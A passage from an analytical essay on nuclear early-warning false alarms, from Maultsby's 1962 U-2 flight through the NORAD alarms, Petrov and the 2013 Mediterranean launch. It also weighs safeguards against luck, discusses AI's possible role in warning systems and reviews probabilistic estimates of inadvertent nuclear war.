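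Ray lists three dangers the designers had in mind: technical failure, human error, and deliberate use by saboteurs or people of "unbalanced mentality". He does not include a sane, well-trained pilot who fires because he is under attack. One of the two pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, a 26-year-old recently out of flight school, faced that possibility on 27 October. As he climbed to look for the U-2, he wondered what he would do if he met MiGs. Dobbs writes that using the missile was almost unthinkable to Schmutz, but it was his only means of defence, and not responding to an attack went against a pilot's instincts.

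The only remaining safeguards were the pilots' discipline and their controllers' radio instructions. These may have been enough, since Schmutz clearly understood what he was carrying. But they are weak safeguards for a nuclear weapon, and Ray acknowledges that the Air Defense Command could not rule out the remote possibility of an "accidental war".

Nobody had to make the choice. The F-102s found Maultsby after he had glided down to about 25,000 feet, some 20 miles from Kotzebue. None of these accounts describes the F-102s meeting a MiG. A fight would have required the MiGs to follow Maultsby across the strait or the F-102s to fly further west.

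A nuclear explosion over the Bering Strait would have been far stronger evidence of war than a lost U-2. It would not strictly have met the later Soviet criterion, which required explosions on Soviet soil, but an anxious commander that day might have ignored the difference.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that American mistakes during the crisis could plausibly have set off a nuclear weapon by accident or convinced one side that the other had attacked. He uses such cases to support a theory about why complex organisations have accidents. Maultsby's flight created both risks, but they depended on different people. Soviet officers could have misread the U-2's flight as an attack even if no F-102s had taken off, and an American pilot could have fired at a MiG even if the Soviets had known the U-2 was lost.

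### Who knew, and when

Strategic Air Command could follow Maultsby because it was reading Soviet air defence reports. Soviet radar stations had to share their tracks with other stations across the country in real time, so they could not use very strong encryption. They sent the data by high-frequency radio, which bounces off the upper atmosphere, so American listening posts picked it up thousands of miles away. In Nebraska, intelligence officers plotted the U-2 and the MiGs on a large screen.

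The Americans at Galena could not have tracked him by radar from nearly 1,000 miles away, as ArcticToday claims they did, because the curve of the Earth would have hidden his plane. The geometry used earlier for the Olenegorsk radar gives a limit of about 600 km (370 miles) for an aircraft at 70,000 feet, even allowing for the bending of radio waves. The National Interest's claim that radars in western Alaska detected the MiGs is more plausible, at least for the later part of the chase.

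General Thomas Power, who headed the command, faced a dilemma because the interception was secret. If his officers told Maultsby exactly where he was, Soviet listeners might realise that the Americans could read their tracking data. Power's headquarters therefore withheld what it knew, while Okimoto and the rescue crew, who did not have the intercepts, worked out Maultsby's position from the stars and the sunrise. Maultsby remained angry for the rest of his life that nobody had given him "a steer".

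The news also took a long time to reach Washington. McNamara heard at 1:41 p.m., an hour and 42 minutes after Maultsby entered Soviet airspace and 13 minutes after he began gliding. The MiGs' best chances to attack him had passed before any civilian leader knew he was missing.

Accounts differ over how McNamara reacted. In 1975 an Air Force general, David Burchinal, remembered him shouting that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The National Security Archive points out that the hotline did not exist yet. McNamara seems much calmer in the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, where he remarks that the Air Force chief has just learned of the loss, says "I must tell Rusk at once", meaning the secretary of state, and comes back after five minutes. Someone condensed these notes from the transcripts in 1976, so they may leave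 out his tone of voice. But they are a better source than Burchinal's story, given his mistake about the hotline.

At about 2 p.m. the Pentagon told the White House that the pilot apparently had gyroscope trouble and that both sides had sent up fighters. In the message, as the National Security Archive quotes it, the Pentagon did not mention that the American fighters carried nuclear missiles. Kennedy may not have known this when he discussed the flight with his advisers.

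That discussion seems to have been brief. Bundy (1962) gives the flight one of the seven items in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected the Soviet government to make "a loud fuss", according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Kennedy decided to say nothing unless it did.

Washington therefore gave Moscow no explanation that day. An early message could have served the same purpose as Norway's notice of its 1995 launch. A message sent at the time of the meeting would have been of limited use, because Maultsby had landed more than an hour and a half earlier. But Strategic Air Command had known about the problem since about 12:30, when a message might still have reached officers who were trying to decide what the aircraft was.

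### Intruder or attacker

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, raised the flight the next day in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, in which he also announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. He complained that the U-2 had crossed the border when both countries had put everything on combat readiness. He asked whether such a plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber", and warned that this might push his government to "a fateful step". He added that the United States had announced that it kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times.

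Soviet radio broadcast this message, though Dobbs calls it private, and Khrushchev was writing for the public as well as for Kennedy. He was also retreating, so he had a reason to stress how dangerous the situation had become and how irresponsibly the Americans had behaved.

Khrushchev's letter does not show that anyone in the Soviet command mistook the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. He warned that this could happen, and in the same passage he called the aircraft a reconnaissance plane. He also asked whether the flight was a provocation, which is different from suspecting an attack. Some popular accounts present the mistake as fact. Evan Andrews, writing for History.com, says that the Soviets sent up the MiGs because they worried that the U-2 could be a nuclear bomber, but none of the documents published with Dobbs's account gives that reason. An air defence force would send fighters after any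 unidentified aircraft that approached its border during a crisis, and the first MiGs took off three minutes before Maultsby crossed the border.

The track showed a single aircraft at 60,000 feet, out of reach of fighters, which was strong evidence of a U-2 on reconnaissance. The B-52, the main American long-range bomber, could not fly much above 50,000 feet. Soviet officers had tracked U-2s before and had shot one down in 1960. Khrushchev's letter also mentions a more recent U-2 flight near Sakhalin, an island off the Soviet Pacific coast. Washington had blamed that flight on bad weather about two months earlier.

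Radio calls to Maultsby suggest the same thing. Twice an unfamiliar voice told him to turn right, first by 30 degrees and then by 35, and the second turn would have taken him deeper into the Soviet Union. The caller used his correct call sign but did not respond when Maultsby challenged him with a code. Nobody has identified the caller, but Dobbs presumes that this was a Soviet attempt to lure Maultsby in. If so, the caller wanted to capture or shoot down an intruder, since guiding a suspected nuclear bomber further inland would make little sense.

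Even if the Soviets recognised the plane as a U-2, they would still have had reason for alarm. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, realised that Soviet leaders might see the flight as a sign of a coming American nuclear attack, since reconnaissance often precedes a strike. The fear would have had some basis, because that same afternoon the American service chiefs were drafting a recommendation to bomb Cuba within two days. Someone in Moscow may have drawn this conclusion, but the evidence for it is Hilsman's worry rather than any record of Soviet thinking.

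Khrushchev dated the flight 28 October. That was the date in Chukotka, just west of the International Date Line, but it was still the evening of the 27th in Moscow. He was probably working from a report written in the Far East. It is unclear whether that report reached Moscow before Maultsby left Soviet airspace. If it didn't, the most senior people who could have misread the flight were regional air defence officers, who had fighters but no say over a nuclear attack on the United States.

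Kennedy replied that afternoon. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he explained that the plane had been collecting air samples and carried no weapons or cameras, and that the pilot had made a "serious navigational error". He expressed regret and promised precautions. Some details were wrong. He wrote that Maultsby had called for help immediately and been guided back to his home base, but Maultsby had glided to an icy airstrip more than 400 miles short of it.

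### Acting before the leaders know

Earlier that morning, another U-2, flown by Major Rudolf Anderson, had passed over Soviet nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo Bay. The Soviet general Grechko was following the flight from a command post in Cuba. According to his later recollections, cited in Cameron's *Alone, Unarmed, and Unafraid Over Cuba* (2017), he feared that Anderson would bring home photographs of the missiles. He tried several times to reach his superiors, failed, and told his men that they would have to take responsibility themselves. They fired two missiles at the plane and killed Anderson about 40 minutes before Maultsby entered Soviet airspace.

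In Washington, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, treated the loss as a Soviet decision and said the Soviets had "fired the first shot". Kennedy doubted that Moscow had ordered the shootdown. He was right if Grechko's account is accurate, but he could not check at the time.

Kennedy had a similar problem with his own forces. When he heard about Maultsby, he laughed and said there was always someone who "doesn't get the word". McNamara then discovered that another U-2 had taken off for the pole on the same route. He ordered it back, and soon afterwards halted U-2 flights until the Air Force could explain what had happened.

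If the MiGs had been able to climb another 10,000 feet, the United States might have lost two U-2s to Soviet fire within about two hours, more than 8,000 km apart. The losses would have had separate causes: a general could not reach his superiors, and a pilot could not see the stars. Kennedy's advisers, knowing neither cause, would have had to judge whether Moscow had ordered both shootdowns.

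## What keeps a misread event from becoming a launch

The MiGs could not fly high enough to reach Maultsby in 1962, but that limit was not designed as a safeguard. In other false alarms, there were deliberate checks, or people had good reasons to doubt the warning. The main checks are a second kind of sensor, continued tracking, the size of the apparent attack, the political situation, direct contact between governments, and a leader's freedom to wait. All of them can fail, and a real rocket is more likely than a computer fault to pass some of them.

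### A second kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that officers should trust a warning only when two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, both indicate an attack. The rule exists because the same event rarely causes a false alarm in both.

Officers checked the American alarm of 9 November 1979 against raw satellite data and found no launches. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on live displays, including those at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects the claim by Forden and colleagues that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and reports that NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could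 not reproduce the failure.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, puts this six minutes after the alarm and says leaders then decided against retaliation, which is probably too dramatic. NORAD officers told Senator Hart they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, and nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president.

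In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos in NORAD's routine computer messages, which normally reported "000" missiles. Strategic Air Command received reports of 2 submarine missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed nothing unusual. The error recurred three days later. This time officers handled it without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), though some crews started their engines again.

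The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, but June seems more likely because the 3 June alarm did come in the early morning, and 2,200 is the sort of number a faulty chip would produce by turning zeros into twos.

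In both years the fault was between the sensors and the screens, so anyone who checked the sensors could find it. But both kinds of sensor can detect a research rocket, so a second sensor helps most if it is watching a different area.

### What Russian satellites saw in 1995 and can see now

In January 1995 Russia had nine Oko satellites, which rose in turn to about 32,000 km over northern Europe. From there they viewed the space above the American missile fields. Russia also had several satellites in geostationary orbit, each staying above one point on the equator. The most important position, over the Atlantic, gave another view of the same fields, so sunlight was unlikely to cause false alarms in both groups at once.

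None of these satellites could reliably detect a Trident launched at sea, but they could show that no missiles were being launched from silos in the United States. Forden and colleagues think this probably persuaded Russian leaders that the rocket was not the start of a coordinated attack. The inference is reasonable, but it does not rule out an attack by Tridents alone.

For about nine months in 2015, Russia had no satellites with which to check a radar alarm. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive* records three working satellites in November 2013 and none by February 2015. Russia launched the first of a new type, Tundra, in November 2015.

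The number of Tundras working in 2026 is uncertain. Four were operational in January 2024 and three in March 2025. By the end of 2025, orbital data suggested that only one might still be working, because the others seemed to have stopped correcting their orbits. That count may be too low, because Tundras can probably pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, which the Okos were not designed to do, and so do not need such exact orbits. The project's page *Early warning* lists four as possibly operational in January 2026. Four could watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

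Russia's radars are in better condition, and new stations have closed the gaps that Forden and colleagues described in 2000. The project still lists the old Dnepr radar at Olenegorsk as operational and its replacement as under construction, though outside observers cannot be sure of the status of either. If another research rocket set off an alarm there, Russian officers might have weaker evidence than in 1995 that no missiles had been launched from American silos.

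One reason not to worry about the loss of satellites is that Soviet planners never built their response around satellite warning. Ryabikhin gives a weaker reason, writing that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before the radars do. That cannot be right for missiles from the American interior, which stay below the radar horizon for much of their flight.

The United States has much fuller coverage. Three of its older Defense Support Program satellites could watch almost the whole Earth. The Space-Based Infrared System succeeded them, and its sixth and last geostationary satellite was launched in August 2022. China had no full-scale warning system when Ryabikhin wrote in 2019. It has been putting infrared warning satellites into orbit, and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning. Little is public about how well the Chinese satellites work or how their crews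 handle false alarms.

### Following the track

The longer a radar follows an object, the better its crew can predict where it will land. On 14 March 1980, when Soviet missiles from the Kuril Islands seemed to threaten Alaska and Oregon, that prediction took five minutes. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wrote the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that he was on the line within a minute and thought the call prudent. But the forces were reacting before anyone knew where the missiles would land. Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the airborne command post was already rolling.

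Odom had faced a worse false alarm five months earlier, when the Mount Hebo radar picked up a falling rocket body and he was told it was a submarine missile fired off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A conference as long as the Kuril one, which lasted five minutes, would have used up all of that time.

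Tracking also helps less when officers fear something other than the impact, as in the blinding scenario of 1995.

### The size of the attack

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The system automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the picture the operators could see from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

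He later explained that an American attack would not consist of only a few missiles. An attack that small would have left nearly all the Soviet forces able to retaliate. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely. He knew that false alarms happened and that the system was still unproven after only nine months in service.

Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He argues that officers higher up would probably have recognised the mistake anyway, and he finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. Petrov still made the right call when he could not know what his superiors would do.

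A later officer in Petrov's position might have had less evidence for judging a warning. Ryabikhin writes that the designers eventually removed the operators' visual channel. They argued that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithms, while an operator is less well trained and may be in a poor emotional state. An operator can still dispute a warning over a separate line, but he no longer has a picture to support his case.

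The size of an apparent attack can also mislead. The 1979 test software simulated a massive attack, so an officer who judged by numbers alone would have believed it. In 1995 a single missile could look like an attack because it might have been meant to blind Russian radar before a larger strike. Russia's published doctrine sets no minimum number of ballistic missiles for a nuclear response. In 2024 Moscow added a clause on the "massive launch" of other aerial weapons, such as aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig points out that the doctrine does not require either kind of attack to be nuclear.

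### Politics, and a call to the other side

Petrov's doubts about a surprise attack show how the political situation works as a check. A warning of war is hard to believe when nothing has led up to one. This may help explain what happened in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

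The check weakens in a crisis, as the odds in the first section showed. Podvig wrote in 2025 that hostility between Washington and Moscow was more intense than at any time since 1962. He also saw some evidence that the danger had made all sides more careful.

A government that doubts a warning could ask the other government about it. Besides their 1971 agreement on unidentified objects, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol in September 1976 on NUCFLASH messages, named after the American code word for nuclear incidents that could create a risk of war. The protocol seems to have stayed secret until 2013.

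But they discussed the alarm of November 1979 only after it was over. After American newspapers reported it, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington took almost three weeks to answer and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting and worried about American "complacency" over false alerts. Moscow also objected to the reply. A six-minute alarm leaves little time to talk, and after exchanges like this one, neither side had much reason to believe the other's denials.

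### Freedom to wait

A leader who can wait without losing the ability to retaliate gives every other check time to work. Whether he can depends mainly on how much of his arsenal would survive an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that believed such figures had little reason to fire early.

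After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that other faults would probably cause more false alerts. He relied on "human safeguards", meaning people who read and judge the data, and saw "no chance" that they would allow an irreversible step. The Pentagon also decided that NORAD's commander must determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Bruce Blair was less confident, arguing that the older insistence on confirming an attack weakened once planners built launch under attack into the war plans of the late 1970s.

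A leader who expects to die in the first few minutes of an attack may not feel free to wait. The Soviet Union partly addressed this fear with Perimeter, the back-up command system behind the stories of a "dead hand". Perimeter meant leaders did not have to act at once, but it left the decision to a few people in a bunker. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that Perimeter runs on AI software, but calls the claim unconfirmed. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, wrote that Perimeter could not prepare a launch order without its crew.

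### A missile over the Mediterranean in 2013

On 3 September 2013, while the United States was considering strikes on Syria, the Russian radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, detected two objects rising over the Mediterranean. Israel and the United States were conducting the first flight test of the Silver Sparrow, an Israeli target missile launched from an aircraft. The second object was probably the missile's nose section, which had separated from the body.

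The event resembled 1995 in several ways. A third party had launched a new kind of missile, and any advance notice had helped little. Israel had sent aviators a warning that mentioned only "naval operation days". Israel's Defence Ministry at first said it was unaware of any launch, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel rattles region with ballistic missile test over Mediterranean* reports that the news raised suspicions of a strike on Syria, until the Russian embassy in Damascus reported no sign of explosions.

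Yet nobody has reported a nuclear alert. Russia's defence minister informed President Putin, and a deputy minister later said that command centres had gone to higher readiness, though this may have been partly for show. The objects' track was reassuring, because they flew about 1,250 km eastwards and the nearest Russian territory was more than 2,000 km from the launch area. The crisis had made an attack on Syria more likely, but had done much less to raise expectations of an attack on Russia.

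Russian officials had the ranges of both objects, and the public confusion was about who had fired them, which radar cannot show. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, was therefore probably too harsh in taking the first press reports to suggest that Russian warning was not much better than in 1995. The launch is still a fairly weak test of the safeguards, because the missile was never heading towards Russia.

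### Safeguards or luck

No state has fired a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, but scholars disagree about how much credit the safeguards deserve. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argues that they worked. The American alarms support his view well, because sensor data contradicted the computer warnings within minutes. Officers also handled the later alarms more calmly than the first; in June 1980, for example, NORAD sent up no fighters.

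Scott Sagan, by contrast, concludes from the same alarms that complex organisations produce accidents their safeguards miss, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned. A routine test of the warning computers caused the 1979 false alarm. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. In March 1980 its commander reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, but within three months a different fault caused new alarms. Sagan adds that a real Soviet missile test at the wrong moment, or a tenser political situation, could have made the outcome worse. He thinks officials learn too little because they blame individual faults, such as a cheap chip or a wrong tape.

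Tertrais's side can reply that such scenarios require more than one coincidence, and that each would still have to get past the remaining checks. If Soviet test missiles had appeared during the false alarm, a few more minutes of tracking should have shown them heading for Kamchatka. Sagan's best answer is that a crisis can weaken several checks at once, so treating them as independent is a mistake.

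Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, stresses luck, meaning outcomes that nobody's control can explain. Maultsby's flight fits his view better than any of the computer alarms does. He also argues persuasively that having avoided war so far cannot show that the safeguards are good. If every serious alarm carried a one in ten chance of war, the world would still get through seven of them almost half the time.

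That is correct, but it does not show that the chance was anywhere near one in ten. Defenders of the safeguards can point to the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The records identify the evidence that exposed the mistake in each case, and officers found it before any leader had to decide. Tertrais has the better case on those alarms, but his confidence is much harder to extend to a severe crisis. The main example there is 1962, when the outcome depended in good part on how high an aircraft could fly.

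Podvig writes that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning equipment as unreliable, which made them readier to dismiss its alarms. This distrust helped protect the Soviet Union. Nobody had designed it as a safeguard, but it wasn't pure chance either, and more reliable equipment might have removed it.

### AI inside the warning system

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a split among scholars over AI in nuclear command. Some expect AI to make early warning faster and more accurate, giving leaders longer to think. Others fear that automated systems will act too quickly for people to step in. Neither side has much direct evidence, because governments publish little about the software in their warning centres. No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare an AI with a trained crew on real warning data.

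Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different use of automation. They gave British members of Parliament and samples of the public an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear use. Respondents found the threat somewhat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, though the results were not consistent. The findings suggest that a government might see an advantage in giving up its freedom to wait, but the study did not test how well an AI reads a radar track.

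The American conferences of 1979 and 1980 give a rough idea of how accurate an AI would have to be. In 18 months, crews held about 3,850 conferences on possible launches. Only two real objects, the Kuril missiles and the falling rocket body, led to a threat assessment conference, a rate of about one in 1,900. An AI that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would have escalated about four cases instead of two. Odom thought at least one of the crews' two escalations was justified.

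An AI could still help with work that crews do badly. Within seconds, it could compare a new track with every launch notice, shipping warning and past flight. The operators at Olenegorsk reportedly feared a reprimand, which an AI would have no reason to do. Given Norway's note from December 1994, it could have matched the Black Brant rocket to the announced launch site and impact areas. But the note probably never reached the crew, and an AI in the same building would not have had it either.

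Unfamiliar events are a harder problem. A system that learns from past flights would have had no example of a Silver Sparrow, or of a rocket as large as the Black Brant leaving Andøya. It might have flagged them as unknown or assigned them to the nearest familiar class, which for the Black Brant was a Trident. Ryabikhin similarly argues that designers base conventional warning software on models of what an enemy might do, and cannot foresee every natural event, provocation or new missile.

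Training data for real attacks is even scarcer, since nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to use simulations, and an AI trained on those might have been especially likely to mistake the test data of November 1979 for a real attack. It would have needed access to the raw sensor data to detect that no missiles were coming.

Reducing false alarms would help, but it would also change how crews treat the ones that remain. Petrov doubted his computer partly because it was new and unproven. An officer whose system has been right for ten years has less reason to doubt it and less practice in doing so. Using AI to search for innocent explanations would therefore be safer than letting it decide whether an attack has begun. Even then, officers would have to remember that a search can find nothing because nobody passed on the notice of a harmless event.

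## How likely a misread event is to end in nuclear use

A rough estimate of the risk multiplies three numbers:

yearly risk ≈ serious misread events per year × chance that one is unresolved when the decision is due × chance that leaders then launch

A serious event here is one that senior officers treat as a possible attack, and it is unresolved until someone establishes that it is harmless. The values below are purely illustrative. The crisis column covers one month of severe crisis and assumes that, because of extra flights and exercises, that month has as many serious events as a whole calm year.

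| | Calm year | One-month crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misread events | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one is still unresolved | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance that leaders then launch | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Risk of nuclear use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400 |

The other eleven months of a crisis year would add almost nothing to that year's risk. With these numbers, the crisis month is 250 times as dangerous as a calm year. Shorter decision times and slower answers multiply the risk by 5, and the leaders' greater readiness to fire multiplies it by another 50. Even if such a crisis came only once in 50 years, crises would contribute about five-sixths of the long-run risk.

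The chance of launch is also the hardest number to estimate, because analysts can count alarms and time how long officers take to explain them, but have no launches to count. If the chance of launch in a crisis were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the risk for the month would fall to 1 in 20,000. If it were 0.5, the risk would rise to 1 in 40.

### Alarms that outlast the decision time

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, compared the rate of American false alarms with the time officers needed to resolve them. They did not model a rogue officer, and Wallace told Peace Magazine that there were "too many locks on the system" for an unauthorised coordinated attack.

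Their data covered 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. Those figures must leave out the routine conferences, which ran into the thousands. NORAD held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis, is consistent with these six conferences, as it counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980.

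Wallace and colleagues concluded that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The estimate combines the number of alarms with the chance that one stays unresolved. It is not the chance of war, because it leaves out whether a leader would fire.

A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays become steadily rarer. The chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time is then

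P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

where w is the decision time and y is the average time officers take to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues, who adopted this approach in 2013, put y at most likely 3.5 minutes. At the average American rate of 143 display conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12. If leaders had ten minutes to decide, each alarm would have a 5.7 per cent chance of outlasting them, and the chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis would be about 49 per cent. With twenty minutes it would be about 4 per cent, and with five minutes 94 per cent.

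The decision times that Barrett and colleagues took from the 1986 study vary greatly depending on which weapon the event is mistaken for. The table lists their most likely values for launch on warning and the chances calculated from them using the formula.

| Apparent attack | Decision time | Chance an alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, detected by the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
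| Land-based missiles, detected by Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles, detected by the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, detected by Russia | About zero | Nearly 100% |

For a rocket that resembles a Trident, as the Norwegian one did, the model leaves no time at all to find the harmless explanation.

The exponential distribution is itself a guess. It implies that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes has the same expected time left as one that has just begun. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data to check this. The result depends on the few alarms that take unusually long to resolve, and an average of 3.5 minutes gives little information about those.

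The 50 per cent figure also depends on counting an unresolved display conference as a warning of attack, though normally only one sensor would have detected anything. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler justify this for a crisis by citing Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that any two of them could justify high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already be pointing to war, so one sensor would be enough. Their *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* adds Blair's point that officers would count the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as evidence of an attack. If officers still insisted on a second sensor in a crisis, the 1986 figure is much too high.

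### An annual probability of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to war, and ran it 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. They put the yearly chance of a crisis between zero and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, or the equivalent of one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. In the model, each crisis lasted 13 to 30 days. They had no Russian counts of false alarms, so they assumed that the American rates applied to both countries.

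| Estimated yearly probability | If leaders might launch in calm or crisis | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks. In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom.

Much of the result comes from the way the model handles events that have never happened. For the chance of launch, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every value from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times leaders had faced a top-level false alarm and held back. After n such cases, the average estimate is

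1 / (n + 2)

Barrett and colleagues found no top-level false alarms during a crisis, so their model sets the average probability that leaders would respond to one by launching at one half. They counted one in calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, so the model assumes that leaders who receive such an alarm in peacetime launch one time in three on average. They write that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

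They used the same formula for the chance that a mid-level alarm, equivalent to a threat assessment conference, goes up to the leaders. A rough version of their calm-period calculation needs only a few steps:

1. The American average of 6 ÷ 7 mid-level alarms a year gives about 1.7 a year for two countries.
2. Over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, that makes about 63 alarms.
3. If none went up to the leaders, the formula gives each new one a 1 in 65 chance of doing so.
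4. The yearly risk is then 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.9 per cent.

This is close to the 1 per cent that calm periods contribute to their mean. But if leaders in a calm period would fire at only one top-level false alarm in a thousand, the same calculation gives about 1 in 38,000 a year. Podvig writes that the Russian General Staff waits for explosions, which suggests one third is far too high for Russia. A single research rocket in peacetime should be even less likely to provoke a launch than an apparent mass attack.

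In the rough calculation, halving the number of mid-level alarms lowers the risk by only about 3 per cent. Fewer alarms also mean fewer past cases in which nothing went wrong, so the formula gives each alarm a higher chance of ending in nuclear use. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in their own results. In reality, halving the number of alarms would probably lower the risk much more.

Barrett and colleagues treat the 1995 rocket, the best-known near miss, as an alarm that led a leader to consider firing, although the alarm may not have reached Yeltsin in time. Excluding the case would reduce n to 0 and raise the assumed chance of a peacetime launch from one third to one half, because this part of the model counts it as evidence of restraint.

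The comparisons between policies are probably more useful than the totals. Barrett and colleagues calculated the effect of keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that it would have as much warning of their missiles as of land-based ones. The median yearly risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time reduced it from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. The size of these reductions depends on the assumptions, but longer decision times should lower the risk under almost any plausible launch probability.

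The estimate also assumes that false alarms arrive at random, so it does not cover someone who stages repeated events or waits for a crisis before staging one.

### Work since 2013

No newer estimate of this risk seems to have replaced the 2013 figures. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, had estimated that deterrence between the two countries has around a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, from all causes. His estimate is similar to the median in the 2013 study but only weakly supports it, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and his figure covers more than false alarms.

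Barrett, who led the 2013 modelling, described three routes from misinterpretation to nuclear use in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, but did not put numbers on them. The first is an early warning false alarm. The second is a conventional war near Russia in which NATO destroys a command post that Russia also relies on for nuclear weapons. The third is a false indication in Perimeter, the Russian back-up command system.

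Barrett mentions that a meteoroid might mislead Perimeter. In October 1990 an asteroid exploded over the Pacific with the energy of more than a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites first registered it as a possible nuclear explosion. The Defense Department took months to establish what it was. About one meteoroid explosion of 20 kilotons or more occurs somewhere on Earth each year, according to the figures he cites. The area within 100 km of Moscow is about 1/16,000 of the Earth's surface, so one that large should occur there about every 16,000 years. Perimeter's communications would also have to fail at about the same time, and its operator would have to let the launch proceed, so this route adds very little to the total risk.

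Barrett pays more attention to crises and launch postures. He points out that only one side may believe there is a crisis. His example is the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which he says Soviet leaders briefly thought was cover for a nuclear strike. A benign event could be especially dangerous in a one-sided crisis, because the side that feels safe has no reason to cancel a test or announce a flight more carefully, while the other side has become more inclined to see an attack.

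Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use fault trees widely, but that applying them to deterrence poses significant challenges. One obvious difficulty is that nobody can repeatedly test how a president acts when he or she believes missiles are on the way, as an engineer can test a valve.

### What people choose with fifteen minutes left

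Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute tried to observe something close to that decision. They built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries a US president's launch codes. From September to December 2021 they recruited Princeton students and Washington policy professionals for it, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project.

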